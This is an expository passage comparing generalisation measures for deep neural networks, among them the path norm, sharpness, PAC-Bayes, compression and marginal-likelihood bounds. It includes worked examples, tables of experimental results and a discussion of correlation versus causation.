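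- **Learning rate.** Norms did better than other measures.

The last result conflicts with the earlier study, in which sharpness measures scored between 0.5 and 0.8 for learning rate and none of the main norms scored above 0.25. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, and that the two studies covered different ranges of settings. So how well a measure does on one collection of networks is weak evidence of how well it will do on another. In both studies, however, the path norm and some PAC-Bayes measures did fairly well on average and spectral measures did badly.

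A measure can fail one comparison out of thousands and still be useful. Some measures usually got about 90% of the comparisons right. After a single rescaling for all the networks, many also predicted the size of the gap with a lower worst error than a constant guess. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) argue in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that the right standard depends on how the measure will be used. Someone deciding whether to collect more data needs a measure that responds correctly to training set size, and can ignore its mistakes about network width.

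### Measures that change when the error does not

Both studies mainly tested whether a measure changes in the right direction. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also looked at how much it changes. They call a measure fragile if small changes in training drastically alter its value or trend while the network's performance stays about the same.

Their main example is the path norm. They calculate it by squaring every weight, giving the network an input of all ones, adding up the outputs and taking the square root. A network with one input, one hidden unit and weights of 2 and 3 has a path norm of √(4 × 9) = 6. Doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the path norm and the predictions unchanged, so this measure avoids the rescaling problem that affects ordinary sharpness. Zhang and Louis then divide by √n, as in a bound.

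They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The test error was similar in all three versions:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Is near 0.1, and both falls and rises |
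| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about 10,000-fold |

A tenfold change in Adam's learning rate could thus change the path norm about a millionfold.

Randomising some of the training labels makes the task harder, so a good measure of the generalisation gap should rise. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm was close to zero and rose as more labels were randomised. At 0.001, it was above 10,000 and fell. Two researchers who had each seen only one of these results would have drawn opposite conclusions.

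Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimiser and learning rate affect which of the many solutions the network reaches. In linear regression, where they could calculate the result, the same norm can keep growing as data is added or level off, depending on which solution the training procedure favours. They have not shown that this happens in ResNet-50.

In one comparison of measures, researchers took pairs of runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and calculated the typical ratio between the two values of each measure. The ratio was 1.7 for a standard PAC-Bayes measure, 2.9 for the path norm, 4.1 for the distance from the starting weights and about 10²⁸ for the product of spectral norms. That product multiplies differences across layers, so a factor of 3.7 per layer is enough to produce a ratio this large in a 50-layer network.

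Some measures were stable. A PAC-Bayes measure that accounts for the size of each weight had a ratio of only 1.09. The number of parameters had a ratio of exactly 1, since training doesn't change it. It is still a poor guide to the gap, so a good measure needs more than stability.

### The same network with larger weights

Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should change with the optimiser, because different optimisers can learn different functions. But they also tested a case in which the function stays exactly the same.

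Normalisation layers can make a network's output independent of the overall size of its weights. For such a network, Zhang and Louis prove that a run with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay computes the same function at every step as an ordinary run, but with larger weights. If the weights grow by an extra 0.1% per step, they are about 22,000 times as large as in the ordinary run after 10,000 steps. In an experiment on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed close to 10%.

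Measures that respond only to relative changes in the weights would pass this test. However, a measure can also fail by changing too little.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds under the same tests

The standard PAC-Bayes measure, one of the better measures in the earlier comparisons, combines the length of the weight vector with the largest amount of noise the network tolerates. Zhang and Louis calculated it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same settings. The test errors differed clearly between datasets, and as the training set grew they fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. But the measure gave nearly the same values for all three datasets at every training set size. Switching from Adam to stochastic gradient descent raised the values slightly for all three, but they stayed close together.

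Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Sanae Lotfi and collaborators, which add a penalty for file size to the compressed network's training error. That training error was large and grew with the training set until it was close to the compressed network's test error. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the file-size penalty hardly changed as the training set grew.

They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the compressed network makes many training errors, and that it does little to explain why the original network, which makes almost no training errors, generalises. They also object that a constant term for file size cannot reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with more data. It is less surprising than they suggest that the term is constant, because whoever calculates the bound chooses in advance how many coordinates describe the network. The penalty still falls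 as the data grow, because the formula divides by n.

### The marginal-likelihood bound

Zhang and Louis favour a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis had developed for two-class problems. It depends on P(S), the probability that a network with random weights gives the right label to every example in the training set S. This probability is the marginal likelihood. For a network f with no training errors:

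−ln(1 − pop(f)) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

The bound fails for at most a fraction δ of training sets. For the rest, it holds with probability at least 1 − γ when f is drawn at random from the functions that fit the training set. Each function's chance of being drawn is proportional to how often random weights produce it.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, δ and γ are both 0.05, and ln(1/P(S)) is 500, so about one random network in 10²¹⁷ fits the data. The numerator is 500 + 9.2 + 3.0 + 3.0 = 515, and dividing by 9,999 gives 0.0515, which bounds the population error at about 5.0%. With random labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings whose probabilities add up to 1, so the average probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and ln(1/P(S)) is typically about 6,930 or more. The bound is then at least 50%, which is correct because no network can predict random labels better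 than chance.

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound depends on the divergence between distributions over weights, so favouring some weight settings over others can loosen the bound even if they all compute the same function. The marginal-likelihood bound avoids this because it depends on the divergence between distributions over functions. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence over functions is never larger than the divergence over weights.

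They also show why the bound follows the error as the training set grows. P(S) is the probability of getting the first label right, times the probability of getting the second right given the first, and so on. When the errors are small, ln(1/P(S)) is therefore roughly the sum of the errors the learner would make on each new example after training on the earlier ones. Dividing by n gives the learner's average error over all the smaller training sets. If the error falls as n^−α, with α below 1, this average is 1/(1 − α) times the current error. With α = 0.5, for example, the bound is about twice the error. The bound is accurate partly because it uses each training label to test what the learner could predict without it, much as held-out data would.

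### Why the bound ignores the optimiser and feature learning

P(S) depends on the architecture, the distribution of random weights and the labelled data, but not on the optimiser, the learning rate or the length of training. The bound therefore cannot fail the tests that the path norm failed, but it also cannot explain why one optimiser generalises better than another. Strictly, it applies to a function drawn at random as described above, not to a network trained by gradient descent. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which the two methods produced similar functions with similar frequencies.

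Estimating P(S) by sampling would require drawing 10²¹⁷ random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis use a Gaussian process. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Valle-Pérez and Louis calculate or estimate the correlations between these outputs, then approximate the probability that every output falls on the correct side of zero.

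The correlations measure how similarly an untrained network represents two inputs. They do not depend on the labels, whereas a practical network can learn new features that make its representations of two cat pictures more similar. The calculation leaves out this feature learning, as the tangent kernel does, and also leaves out the network's width. Zhang and Louis accept that the bound could do badly on tasks where feature learning matters, and recommend repeating their tests on such tasks.

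Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 architectures and five standard image datasets, and it followed changes in the labels, the dataset, the training set size and the architecture. Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same shuffle to every image doesn't change the task for a fully connected network, because its architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Its test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When they shuffled the training and test images independently, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. For ResNet-50 on the independently shuffled images, the path norm ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule.

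### Seven requirements for a predictor

Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven things a theory for predicting the error should do, and judge several families of bounds against them. In the table, "Mixed" includes cases where they found too little evidence.

| Requirement | VC dimension | Norms and margins | Sharpness and PAC-Bayes | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the difficulty of the data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
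| Follows training set size | No | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| Follows changes of architecture | No | Mixed | Mixed | Yes |
| Follows changes of optimiser | No | Mixed | Yes | No |
| Is not vacuous | No | No | Mixed | Yes |
| Is quick to compute | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
| Has a rigorous proof for the network in use | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |

These verdicts are informal and date from 2020, and in the last column the researchers are judging their own bound. Some verdicts in the other columns now look too generous. The PAC-Bayes measure that did not distinguish MNIST from CIFAR-10 belongs to a family given a "yes" for data difficulty, and the path norm's reversal under label noise is evidence against the "yes" for norms. Louis is an author of both papers, so the marginal-likelihood bound still needs tests by people who did not develop it.

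No family meets all seven requirements. Gastpar and colleagues proved that no formula can be accurate in every overparameterised case, so any successful predictor will probably rely on assumptions about the data or the algorithm.

### Correlation and cause

Changing one setting at a time removes the influence of the other settings, but it doesn't show that the measure causes the gap. A higher learning rate might reduce sharpness and thereby the gap, or it might reduce both separately. The rank correlation would be the same in either case, but in the second, lowering sharpness some other way would not reduce the gap.

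Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a test of conditional independence. They asked how much a measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap once up to two of each network's settings are known. A score of 0 means no help and 1 means a perfect prediction. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054 in its worst case, about what the true gap scored with random errors of 5 points added. The spectral-norm bound scored 0.036, more than the path norm's 0.024, because the score does not depend on the direction of the relationship, and a measure that is reliably wrong is still informative. The test cannot control for all seven settings at once because almost nothing would be left to vary. Jiang and colleagues call their approach only a small step towards identifying causes.

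Changing the measure directly gives stronger evidence. Dziugaite and colleagues use the example of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the shortest weight vector giving every training example a margin of at least 1. The length of that vector appears in a valid bound and can predict the error well, because it reflects how far apart the classes are. But it does not cause the error, since doubling all the weights after training leaves every prediction unchanged. The run with the exponentially growing learning rate similarly increases the weights of a deep network without changing its predictions, which shows that the overall size of the weights does not cause the gap when the output doesn't depend on it.

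Most measures are harder to change in isolation. SAM lowers sharpness, for example, but it also changes which solution the network reaches. Researchers can add a measure to the training loss as a penalty, but Jiang and colleagues explain that if this doesn't reduce the gap, it doesn't prove that the measure is irrelevant. The penalty might make the loss too difficult to minimise, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low, so that the penalty has little effect.
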